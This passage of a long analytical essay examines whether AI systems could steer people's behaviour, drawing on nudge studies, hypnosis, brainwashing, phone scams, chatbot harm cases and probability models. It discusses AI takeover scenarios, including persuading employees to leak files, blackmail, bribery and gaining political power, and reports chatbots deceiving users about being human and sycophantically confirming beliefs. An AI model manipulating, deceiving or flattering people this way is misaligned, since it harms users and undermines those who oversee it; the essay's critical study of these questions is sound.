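Programs can set goals as well as send messages. Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, gave 64 people either a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day or a goal that a program adjusted to be difficult but achievable. After ten weeks, both groups were walking less than in the first days of the study, by 1,350 steps a day with the fixed goal and 390 with the adjusted one. The program therefore slowed the decline by 960 steps a day but did not prevent it.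 (The researchers had already encouraged everyone to walk during those first days, so the starting figures were probably higher than normal.)

Simpler methods can do about as well. In *Effectiveness of a Web-Based, Computer-Tailored, Pedometer-Based Physical Activity Intervention for Adults*, people wore a step counter and could request advice written by a computer. Their average rose from 8,760 steps a day to 9,235 after one month and 9,484 after three. Compared with the change in the control group, the gain was about 1,000 steps a day after one month and about 760 after three.

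### Pokémon Go

In July 2016, the mobile game *Pokémon Go* gave millions of people a reason to walk to particular places. Its map placed imaginary creatures and useful items at real locations, and players had to go there to collect them. Players also had to walk several kilometres to hatch certain eggs. In Japan, McDonald's paid to make its restaurants game locations.

In *Gotta catch'em all!* (2016), Howe, Suharlim and colleagues measured how Pokémon GO affected walking. They asked 1,182 young American adults for the step counts their iPhones had recorded automatically, and compared 560 players with non-players. In the first week after installing the game, players walked 955 more steps a day than expected, or about ten minutes of extra walking. The increase then shrank and was gone by the sixth week. A simple daily habit typically takes about two months to form, which is longer than the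 increase lasted.

*Influence of Pokémon Go on Physical Activity* (Althoff, White and Horvitz, 2016) used data from fitness bands and web searches to measure how the game affected walking. People who had often searched for details of the game walked 1,473 more steps a day over 30 days, an increase of about a quarter. These were the most enthusiastic players, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone who installed the game.

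A game with rewards spread across a city moved people much further than a HeartSteps prompt did, and to places the game's designers had chosen. But the players had downloaded it for fun, and many lost interest.

### Who was willing, who knew and who could stop

The participants in these studies had different reasons to move and different chances to resist.

| Case | Did they want to make the movement? | Did they know about the steering? | Could they stop? |
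|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected walking tests | Yes, they were walking to a virtual target | Yes | Yes, by taking off the headset |
| Virtual reality games | They wanted to play, but had not agreed to the destination | Almost none did | Yes, but few saw any reason to |
| Distorted living room | They had agreed to explore | They saw the distortions but did not know their purpose | Yes, they could leave the room |
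| Music | They were already walking or running | They heard the music, and in some studies knew they should follow it | Yes |
| Self-driving car | They wanted to avoid a crash | They saw the car's move but may not have guessed its purpose | They could refuse to give way, at the risk of a simulated crash |
| Robot in smoke | They wanted a way out | They saw the robot but did not know that the fire was staged | Yes, they could use the familiar exit |
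| HeartSteps | Yes, they had volunteered for help with walking | Yes | Yes, by ignoring the prompt |
| *Pokémon Go* | Yes, in order to play | They could see that the game rewarded walking | Yes, by closing the app |

A planner can shift the route of someone wearing a headset by metres, and can shift people's routes much further when they want something at the destination. It can change a runner's pace by a few per cent, and its well-timed message can prompt someone to take a short walk sooner. In each case, the person was already moving or had a goal that the movement served.

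None of these studies made someone carry out a complex movement they were trying not to make. The reflexes at the start of this section don't require willingness, but a planner can't combine blinks and stumbles into a complex action such as walking to a bank. The players in headsets ended up in places they hadn't chosen, but we don't know whether they would have gone if they had known and objected. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve an experiment that tried to move people after they had refused, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that it can't happen. Much of what we know about pressuring reluctant people comes from outside the laboratory, including cases in which callers or chatbots have sent people on errands.

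## Cases of extreme compliance

People who believe that words and setting alone can take control of a person usually cite hypnotists, prison camps, telephone impostors and, more recently, chatbots. In some of these cases, people really did things they would normally refuse to do. How much control a case demonstrates depends on what else was influencing the person and how many other people refused.

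### Hypnosis

In hypnosis, one person asks another to relax and concentrate, then makes suggestions, for example that an arm has become too heavy to lift. Some people feel the arm grow heavy by itself, and others feel nothing. The Stanford scale, a standard test, measures how many of 12 suggestions a person responds to. Roughly one person in ten responds to nearly all of them, about as many respond to hardly any, and most fall in between.

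These differences last. *On the Degree of Stability of Measured Hypnotizability over a 25-Year Period* (Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo, 1989) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the first and last hypnotizability scores of 50 people. A hypnotist's success therefore depends heavily on the person being hypnotized, which is one reason stage hypnotists test the audience before choosing volunteers.

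Two early experiments, both with hidden precautions to keep everyone safe, seemed to show that hypnosis could make people do dangerous things. In 1939, Loyd Rowland asked hypnotised people to pick up a rattlesnake and to throw acid at an assistant. In 1952, P. C. Young repeated the experiment, and seven of his eight participants did things under hypnosis that they recoiled from when awake. But neither researcher put as much pressure on people who were awake as on people who were hypnotised.

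Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, made a fairer comparison. They chose six students who could enter deep hypnosis and six who had not responded to it at all. They told the second group to pretend to be hypnotised, and the hypnotist did not know which students were pretending. He asked each student to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with a bare hand and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible sheet of glass protected the students from the snake, and the researchers secretly replaced the acid with a harmless liquid before the throwing task. Other students went through much the same procedure without hypnosis or pretence.

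| Students | What the experimenter's manner conveyed | How many threw the liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | He expected them to obey | 5 of 6 |
| Pretending to be hypnotised | He expected them to obey | 6 of 6 |
| Awake | He expected them to obey | 5 of 6 |
| Awake | He expected them to refuse | 1 of 6 |

The sixth hypnotised student became upset at the sight of a harmless lizard and did not reach the dangerous tasks. When Orne and Evans informally showed the tasks to fellow academics, all of them refused even to take out the coin.

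Afterwards, nearly all the students who had obeyed said they had felt safe because they believed responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. Some assumed that the snake had no venom, and others that the assistant would duck. So they had not knowingly tried to injure anyone. They obeyed because they trusted the experimenter and the university, and hypnosis did not measurably increase their obedience.

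The experiment doesn't prove that hypnosis can never make someone commit a crime. Orne (1962), in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, had reviewed experiments and criminal cases and found the question unresolved. Experiments may be unable to settle it, because researchers can only set safe tasks and participants can guess this.

### Prisoners in Korea and China

Prisoners have much less reason to trust the people giving them orders. During the Korean War (1950–1953), captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ weapons, and 21 American prisoners refused to go home when the war ended. Some Western civilians came out of Chinese prisons praising their captors. Journalists called this "brainwashing", and many readers thought communist scientists had found an irresistible technique, perhaps based on Pavlov's work with dogs.

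In *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956), the American doctors Hinkle and Wolff concluded that communist interrogators' methods were refinements of old police practices. They drew on intelligence sources and on examinations of released prisoners, some of whom they observed for weeks. The CIA's *Brainwashing from A Psychological Viewpoint* likewise found that the interrogators had used no drugs, hypnosis or new psychological principles.

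Soviet interrogators usually isolated a prisoner, but guards in China put him in a cell with about seven others who had already begun to "reform". These cellmates criticised everything he said, and might beat him or keep him awake. He had no privacy and no news from outside. They accepted him only if he confessed, and the interrogator often then demanded a new confession that went further. Hinkle and Wolff describe prisoners who wept, fell into despair and then felt intense relief when the group welcomed them. Even so, some people who were inclined to conform from the start held out for years.

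The airmen provide one of the few success rates for this kind of pressure. The captors interrogated 78 of them about germ warfare, and 38 confessed. The captors had picked both the men and the act in advance, which makes this a much harder test than finding someone who happens to be willing. They kept some men in unheated huts or holes in the ground, deprived them of food and sleep, beat them and staged mock executions. Some resisted for months, while others gave in after little more than a threat. Rank, education and religion did not predict who confessed.

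Among ordinary prisoners of war, the captors changed behaviour far more than belief. Schein's *Brainwashing* (1960) describes how the captors separated officers from their men, planted informers and delivered mail mainly when it contained bad news. Prisoners who signed peace petitions or made broadcasts got better food and more freedom. Estimates of how many collaborated range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration. But Schein found virtually no conversions to communism. The 21 Americans who stayed behind were about 0.5% of those who survived captivity. Hinkle and Wolff think most of the 21 feared prosecution at home for informing on other prisoners.

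Chinese prisons had more success with a few unusual Western civilians. According to Hinkle and Wolff, the "brain-washed" civilians they studied had few ties at home, spoke fluent Chinese and had chosen to stay in China after the revolution, and most already sympathised with socialism. They remained openly pro-communist for up to several months after release, then most returned roughly to their earlier views. Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full procedure, and says only a few came out professing communist beliefs.

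A few changes did last. Lifton (1961), an American psychiatrist, interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese name for the programme, and later revisited some of them for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. A French Jesuit from outside the original group, whom Lifton calls Father Simon, still defended his captors three and a half years after his release and described prison as "one of the best periods of my life", though he had kept his religion. He had longed to stay in China, and colleagues remembered him as a man of strong but changeable enthusiasms who had once been just as devoted to America. A missionary's daughter who had also seemed converted, however, was becoming steadily more critical of the Chinese government by the time of Lifton's follow-up.

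Former prisoners' accounts call for caution. One bishop told another former prisoner that he had confessed nothing, which Lifton knew was untrue. Survivors who want to seem strong may understate how far they gave in, and those who fear prosecution may claim they had less choice than they did.

These cases are also weak evidence for control by words alone, because the captors used hunger, cold and beatings, which act on the body directly. An AI system that communicates through a screen can't do any of this, or stop someone from walking out or ringing a friend. Captors who controlled nearly everything in a person's life for months or years got about half of the airmen to confess, but permanently changed very few people's beliefs.

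### Impostors on the telephone

An impostor has far less control than a jailer but can still lead people to commit serious abuse. In 2004, a man telephoned a McDonald's restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and said he was a police officer investigating a theft. He persuaded an assistant manager, Donna Summers, to detain and strip-search an 18-year-old employee, Louise Ogborn. Summers then left Ogborn with Walter Nix, Summers's fiancé, who followed the caller's instructions and sexually abused Ogborn. The ordeal lasted more than three hours.

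The courts did not treat obedience as an excuse. Summers received probation for a misdemeanour, and Nix went to prison for five years, according to CTV News' *Ex-McDonald's worker wins lawsuit over strip search*. A jury acquitted the man accused of making the call, so no court has established who the caller was. However, police said the calls stopped after his arrest. In 2007, another jury ordered McDonald's to pay $6.1 million to Ogborn and $1.1 million to Summers, who had argued that the company should have warned her.

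An appeal court upheld Ogborn's award. It found that McDonald's lawyers knew about earlier hoax calls but had not warned or trained staff, according to QSRweb's *McDonald's strip-search victim has $6.1 million verdict upheld* (2009). Roth's *Court Upholds $6 Million McDonald's Strip Search Verdict* reports more than 30 such calls to McDonald's restaurants between 1994 and 2004.

At least two other employees at the same restaurant refused the caller's instructions, and the second refusal led Summers to check his story and end the hoax. This fits experiments by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 participants went on to the highest level. When he gave his orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 did, and some of the others gave weak shocks while assuring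 him that they were raising the voltage.

In a "digital arrest" scam, criminals pose as police officers or judges on a video call and tell the target to stay on camera until the case is settled. Indian law has no such procedure. India's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that people reported 123,672 of these scams and related crimes in 2024, up from 39,925 in 2022. Reported losses in 2024 were about 19.4 billion rupees (roughly $230 million). Victims have included S. P. Oswal, the 82-year-old chairman of a large textile company, who stayed under video surveillance for two days, attended a fake Supreme Court hearing and transferred 70 million rupees.

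"Virtual kidnapping" has two main forms. In one, the caller pretends to be holding a relative hostage and demands a ransom. In the other, the caller frightens someone, often a student living abroad, into hiding and sending their family fake evidence of a kidnapping. In December 2023, police in Utah found a 17-year-old Chinese exchange student alone in a tent in freezing weather. He believed his family was in danger, and his parents had already paid about $80,000. Police in New South Wales recorded eight similar cases in 2020, in which families paid a total of 3.2 million Australian dollars.

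The student's case comes closer to remote control of movement than anything in the previous section. He did something difficult, frightening and unpleasant for days because strangers told him to. But the callers still had to give him a reason, and anyone who believed that staying at home would bring harm to their parents might also leave. A skilled impostor creates a false situation in which obeying seems sensible, and keeps the target away from anyone who could expose it. If the student had been able to speak freely to his parents, the scheme would probably have failed.

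### The people who hung up

News reports and police files mostly record the calls that worked. Suppose an impostor telephones 10,000 people and gets 10 of them to do something extreme. Those ten cases prove that such control can happen, but they don't show that the caller could control a person chosen in advance. For someone picked at random from the 10,000, the chance of success would be only 0.1%.

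The caller can make the rate look much higher by dropping people who refuse early. Perhaps 9,000 hang up at once, another 900 refuse the first small request, and 90 of the remaining 100 refuse a larger one. A reporter who interviewed only the last 100 would conclude that the caller controlled one person in ten, and one who interviewed only the final ten would find that the method had worked every time. The FBI has described criminals in Mexico who searched this way, dialling one number after another in wealthy American neighbourhoods until someone believed them.

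Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed. If the strip-search hoaxer succeeded in 30 restaurants, he might have called 60, a success rate of 50%, or 3,000, a rate of 1%. India's figures have the same gap, because they count complaints rather than calls. They also leave out victims who were too ashamed to complain, so even the number of successes is uncertain.

A 0.1% rate of obedience could mean that everyone has a 0.1% chance of obeying on a given day, depending on how tired or worried they are. It could also mean that ten people in 10,000 obey almost every time and the rest never do. In that case, a planner who could identify those ten would have reliable control over them.

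But such rare people are hard to find. Suppose a test correctly flags 90% of the people who would obey and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Applied to the 10,000, it would flag nine of the ten, plus about 100 people who would refuse, so only about 8% of those flagged would obey. That is about 80 times the original rate, which would save a criminal a great deal of time. The test would still be of little use to someone who wanted to control a particular official or executive, who would probably not be among those flagged.

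### Chatbots and dangerous acts

Chatbots reach far more people than any caller, so even a rare outcome can affect many people. In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. An outcome that affected one in ten million of them would affect 80 people.

Jaswant Singh Chail's case was one of the earliest to reach a court. On Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19, he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

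The judge found that Chail had become psychotic, but that he had thought about killing, and had acted on those thoughts, before he became psychotic. Earlier in 2021 he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family, and he did not install Replika until December. The chatbot encouraged him when a friend might have raised the alarm, and it may have strengthened his resolve, but the court did not find that it had given him the idea.

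The evidence in the case of Thongbue Wongbandue comes from journalism rather than a court's findings. Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had been mentally impaired since a stroke. He had flirtatious conversations with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to meet it, although his wife tried to stop him. He fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries a few days later. Reuters published parts of the conversations that August.

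Here the chatbot does seem to have given Wongbandue his reason to travel. He went to a place it had named to meet someone who did not exist, much as an impostor's victim acts on a false story. But nothing in Reuters' account suggests that anyone at Meta wanted him to travel, so this was not steering toward a target set in advance. His impairment probably also made him easier to deceive than most users.

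Several lawsuits make stronger claims. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, killed himself in October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had convinced his son that it was conscious and in love with him, and had given him a series of imaginary missions. According to the complaint, one mission sent him, armed, to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that never came, and Gemini later encouraged him to kill himself. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

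If the allegations are accurate, this case is much more serious than Chail's, because the chatbot would have proposed the journey and its purpose. But a complaint gives only one side's account, supported by messages that side selected. A court would need to see the whole conversation and know what Gavalas had asked Gemini to imagine, his state of mind beforehand and any warnings he ignored.

Other families have sued over suicides. In January 2026, relatives of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his death. In the same month, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits by families of young users, including one by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself in 2024. Because companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.

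A chatbot can contribute to harm without any plan to cause it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Someone who suspects that their neighbours are spying on them may get a sympathetic reply, feel more certain and return with a bigger suspicion for the chatbot to accept. This is a closed loop, but the user supplies much of the direction. It can continue all night, past the point where a friend might become alarmed or bored.

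### The developers' estimates

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method could alter the figures considerably.

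These are estimates of how many people showed signs of trouble, whether or not ChatGPT caused the trouble. About 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would receive messages from many suicidal people even if it had no effect on anyone.

*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), used a language model to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a far-fetched belief. About 1 in 2,100 had a severe potential to replace the user's values with Claude's, as when someone asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts Claude's answer. About 1 in 6,000 had a severe potential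 to lead the user to act against their own values, perhaps by sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people, so their figures can't be compared directly. A person who has 20 conversations a week has 20 chances to enter Anthropic's count. "Potential" is also a weaker standard than actual harm. The researchers usually could not see what someone did after closing the chat, but they did find some users who later said they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

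Sharma and colleagues found that many users repeatedly asked Claude what to do, accepted the answer with little argument and rated the conversation highly. Users were rarely passive victims of a chatbot pursuing its own goals.

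## Whether small effects can be combined into full control

The methods described so far have limited effects. A program can bias choices between two buttons, a chatbot can shift an opinion by several points, and an impostor who makes enough calls can find someone who obeys. Believers in arbitrary behavioural control think that a sufficiently capable AI system could combine such effects and get any chosen person to do anything. Bill Jackson is sceptical, but he gives the core of the argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

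1. For every action your body is capable of, there is some state of your brain from which you would perform it.
2. What you see and hear changes the state of your brain.
3. So some sequence of sights and sounds would lead you to perform any action.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, although the first is hard to deny if you think brains produce behaviour, and the second is plainly true. Opening a window changes the temperature of a room, and a room can in principle be at 200°C, but no pattern of opening and closing the window will heat it that far. Even if a suitable sequence exists, the planner has to find it and deliver it before chance events spoil the plan.

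### States that exist but are out of reach

Engineers call a system controllable if some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Many systems are not controllable, and an invented example shows why. Suppose an AI system wants an employee's password. Let a be the employee's urge to hand it over and b the employee's suspicion, both starting at zero. Every urgent message raises both by the same amount, u, and both fade by a tenth before the next message:

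a(t+1) = 0.9 × a(t) + u(t)

b(t+1) = 0.9 × b(t) + u(t)

The employee gives in only if the urge to comply (a) exceeds the suspicion (b) by 5. Urgent messages always keep a and b equal, so no series of them will work, however long or cleverly timed. The planner needs a different kind of message that raises the urge more than the suspicion, such as one from a colleague's stolen account. A more intelligent planner is more likely to find such a message if one exists.

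Neuroscientists have applied the same mathematics to the brain. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes models that treat the brain as a network of connected regions and calculate how much input would move it from one pattern of activity to another. Reaching a nearby pattern tends to take little input, and reaching a distant one often takes more. The models assume that the brain responds in a simple, noise-free way, and researchers have mostly not worked out which patterns correspond to psychological states such as wanting to help someone. The models also let the input act on brain regions directly, whereas a planner can only influence the brain through the eyes and ears. This work makes it plausible that some states are much harder to reach than others, but the models can't be used to identify which actions are out of reach.

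The length of the sequence also matters. Most people's hands are physically capable of playing a Beethoven sonata. Years of lessons might get a beginner to play one, but no sequence lasting one minute will. Similarly, the brain state in which a contented person would abandon their family may require memories and grievances that take years to build up.

### Ten words, and how to find them

Caplan's claim that no ten words could make him kill himself concerns one person, one very short message and one act he has strong reasons to avoid. He can't have checked every such message, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10^47 strings of ten words. His confidence rests instead on his view that a reader understands words and then decides what to do.

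The same number is a problem for a planner. If a billion people each read a new string every second for a century, they would read about 3 × 10^18 strings, a negligible fraction of the total. So the planner can't find the right string by trial and error and must rely on a response model. Such a model's predictions are least trustworthy for messages unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as covariate shift.

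Ten words can still be powerful if the reader has a reason to act on them. The message "We have your daughter. Do exactly what we tell you" could get a parent to do many things they would normally refuse. This is consistent with Caplan's point, because the threat works through the parent's wish to protect the child and would not get the same parent to harm her.

Jackson compares an AI system limited to sending text with a superhuman chess program that starts without half its pieces. He thinks such a program would lose to a mediocre player. But versions of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that start without their queen have beaten many strong players in fast games, partly by steering them into positions where people make mistakes. Some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome, but nobody knows how severe a handicap it is to be limited to text.

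Part of that handicap is that the planner can learn very little about the person. Jackson points out that two computers can show identical screens while one runs Linux and the other Windows, so an attack that works on one fails on the other. Suppose someone types to a chatbot for eight hours every day at 40 words a minute, and each word reveals a generous 10 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The chatbot would receive about 70 million bits in a year. The brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, so this is less than one bit per million connections.

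A planner can predict some behaviour without knowing every connection, just as a forecaster can predict rain without tracking every molecule of air. Someone's stated plans for the evening may be enough to predict where they will be at eight o'clock. But making someone's arm move one inch to the left against their will may depend on the details that the planner can't observe.

### When noise ruins the plan and when it doesn't

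Jackson also suggests that behaviour may be like the weather, where small errors grow until a forecast is useless. Suppose that a planner's estimate of someone's state is off by 1%, and that the error doubles every minute:

error after t minutes = 1% × 2^t

Suppose a planner's estimate of a person's state starts with a 1% error that doubles every minute. The error reaches 100% after about 6.6 minutes, and measuring the person's state a hundred times more accurately would delay this by only another 6.6 minutes. The doubling time is invented, and a real one would vary with what the planner was trying to predict. A closed-loop planner can correct its estimate as it goes, but only for changes that affect something it can observe.

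Yet people often do predictable things in spite of noise. If you ask a friend to meet you at the station at six, they will probably be there even if they miss a bus, get caught in the rain and take a long phone call on the way. They correct for these disturbances because they want to arrive. A planner who gives someone a reason to act therefore doesn't have to make these corrections. If the person rejects the action, they will correct in the same way to get back to what they were doing, and the planner has to overcome each correction. This may be why the successful experiments on movement used goals that people already had.

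### Choosing the target

Jackson's objections are strongest when the planner must control a particular person and produce a particular action. A real attacker may have more freedom. Suppose 50 employees have access to a secret file, and an AI system has a 2% chance of persuading any one of them to leak it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

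An attacker who needs to fool the head of the company still has only a 2% chance. The 64% figure also depends on the employees not talking to each other, because the first to receive a suspicious message may warn the other 49.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* extends this idea to political power. An AI system could support many ambitious people at once, drop those who fail and put more effort into those who make progress. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI system could also wait for one. The essay includes an objection from the author's friend, who thinks that society adapts to new methods of gaining power and pushes back, whereas a hacker can suddenly take control of a computer that was working normally.

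Both views could be right about different attacks, because a single leak may happen before anyone can respond, whereas a political takeover gives many people time to respond. Neither attack would amount to arbitrary control over a chosen person, though a leak may harm the file's owner just as much without it.

### Combining the best persuaders

A second reply comes from a believer in superpersuasion on LessWrong, who argued that some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders already have an almost magical effect on some listeners. Each may fail with most people, but in this view most people are susceptible to at least one such persuader, so a machine that combined all their skills could persuade nearly anyone.

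Whether this works depends on how much overlap there is among the people each persuader can win over. Suppose five persuaders can each win over 20% of people. If each wins over a different 20%, a machine that could imitate all five and choose the right one for each person would win over everybody. If all five win over the same 20%, the machine would do no better than any one of them. People's responses to hypnosis are stable, which suggests that some people are more open to suggestion than others, so at least some overlap seems likely.

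Some skills may also be difficult to transfer to an AI system. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives the examples of Charles Manson, who used drugs and power games to control his followers, and Daryl Davis, a Black musician who befriended Ku Klux Klan members in person and got people to leave the group. An AI system that used Davis's words might not have the same effect. Jackson argues that famous leaders also owed much to circumstances. Rasputin influenced the Russian royal couple largely because the Tsarina believed he could heal her son, and people outside his influence murdered him.

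Another objection on the forum is that developers can't train a model to be much more persuasive because they have no scalable way to measure persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used recorded opinion changes to choose a chatbot's replies, which weakens this objection for ordinary persuasion. The objection is much stronger for out-of-character acts, because no one has thousands of recorded examples of them for a program to learn from.

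### Threats, bribes and lies

Much disagreement about superpersuasion comes from people defining the word differently. One forum user rejected the idea for a year and a half because they imagined a normal conversation after which the listener "magically" agreed. They changed their mind when a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception also count.

All three are forms of steering that let a planner get results without changing what someone values. A person who still hates the idea of leaking a file may do it to keep an affair secret. But they require resources that intelligence alone doesn't provide. Jackson notes that a mediocre car salesman can at least offer a ride in a nice car. A briber needs money and a way to deliver it, and a blackmailer needs a real secret or a convincing lie.

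An AI system might acquire such resources. Jackson thinks one of the most plausible routes to great influence is for it to run a company or government better than people can, which would give it authority and money. But even severe pressure doesn't guarantee obedience. The captors of the American airmen in Korea could starve and beat them, and about half still refused to confess.

### Ten steps in a row

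A complicated plan needs several things to go right in succession. The target may have to answer a message, trust the sender, keep the conversation secret, travel somewhere and so on. If a plan has ten steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.7^10 ≈ 2.8%

To have an even chance of completing the plan, the planner would need each step to succeed about 93% of the time.

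Retrying can help a lot. If the planner gets three independent tries at each step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. The chance of completing all ten steps is then 0.973^10, or about 76%. But this assumes that someone who has refused twice is as likely to agree the third time as someone who has never heard the request.

The result changes a great deal under other assumptions.

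| How people respond, with an average first-try success rate of 70% | Chance of completing ten steps with one try each | Chance with up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Every try is independent | 2.8% | 76% |
| Each refusal halves the chance on the next try, but the person forgets it by the next step | 2.8% | 17% |
| Each refusal halves the chance on every later try, including at later steps | 2.8% | 4.2% |
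| The person leaves after the first refusal | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 70% of people always agree and 30% always refuse | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, retrying doesn't help because the people who refuse will never agree. The plan still succeeds with 70% of people, because anyone who agrees to the first step will agree to all the others. Multiplying averages therefore gives the right answer only if the same person might agree at one step and refuse at another.

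There is experimental evidence that people resist persuasion more when they know it is coming. In *Warning, distraction, and resistance to influence* (1965), Freedman and Sears told some teenagers ten minutes ahead that a speaker would argue against letting teenagers drive. The talk persuaded them less than it did teenagers who had no warning. Someone who has just refused a request has had a similar warning about the next attempt.

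But a refusal can also make the next attempt more likely to succeed. In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975), Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues asked students to accompany young offenders on a trip to the zoo. When this was the first request, 17% agreed, compared with 50% of those who had just refused to work as an unpaid counsellor for two years. The second request seemed like a concession, and students felt they should make one in return. A planner could therefore include a refusal in the sequence on purpose. This works only if the next request is smaller than the refused one, so it doesn't help a planner who needs to ask for more.

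A planner might start with a small request and build up to larger ones. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser asked householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their garden. Of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign, 76% said yes, compared with 17% of those who received only the large request. Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects.

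### Published effects and real ones

A planner who multiplies the success rates of individual steps needs accurate rates. If the true rate at each step is 60% instead of 70%, the chance of completing ten steps with one try at each falls from 2.8% to 0.6%. Published experiments often report inflated effects, and research on nudges shows by how much.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 440 effects from over 200 studies of nudges. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would make nudges a fairly strong tool. It also found signs of publication bias, journals' preference for positive results.

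Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and many researchers test it on two groups of 50 people. With groups that small, an estimate has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate will be at least about four times the true effect, even if all the researchers are honest.

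Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They combined several models of how publication bias might work, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. They also repeated the analysis with only the most precise estimate from each study.

| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise estimates only |
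|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as comparing someone's energy use with their neighbours' | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as enrolling people unless they opt out | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After correction, the data in the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues fitted an average effect of zero about as well as an effect above zero. The most precise estimates alone favoured a real effect by about three to one. Effects also varied between studies, so some nudges may work even if the average one does not. The reanalysis therefore doesn't prove that nudges don't work, although its title is easy to misread that way. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect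 of Nudging?* (2026) describes its adjusted average as approximately zero.

Some critics reject the average itself. Replication Index argues that a single number can't describe the effect of any particular nudge, because hundreds of different interventions will not all have the same effect. The methods blog Data Colada likewise calls such averages meaningless, even when they are corrected for bias. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that corrections based on false assumptions about the extent of publication bias lead to false estimates.

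According to Conti and colleagues, a larger synthesis of 1,638 studies and about 30 million people found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations. The estimate fell to 0.004 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Such corrections can lower an estimate too much, so the synthesis did not settle the matter.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining the complete records, including failed trials, of two organisations that run nudge trials for American governments. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, nudges in 126 government trials with 23 million people raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

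DellaVigna and Linos attributed the gap mainly to selective publication and small samples in the academic trials. This means that much of the gap arose because the journals overstated the effect of nudges, rather than because nudges worked less well outside universities. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) criticises the academic average because it combines invalid tests and results that can't sensibly be compared. The 1.4-point figure comes from a fuller record, but it also averages very different trials.

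Most nudges are simple, such as a reworded letter that everyone receives. Their small average effect doesn't set a limit on what a program could achieve if it talked to people individually and adjusted to their replies. But it is a good reason not to base a ten-step plan on the success rates in published papers.

### Adding small effects over time

A planner may not need a long chain of separate successes if it can repeat a small effect until it becomes a large one. Suppose each message shifts someone's attitude by an amount e, and a fraction k of the accumulated shift survives until the next message. After many messages, the total approaches:

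e / (1 − k)

If each message adds 0.1 standard deviations and 90% of the accumulated effect lasts until the next message, the total approaches 1 standard deviation. If only half lasts, the total never exceeds 0.2, no matter how many messages are sent. The formula also assumes that the hundredth message works as well as the first, but people usually get bored or annoyed.

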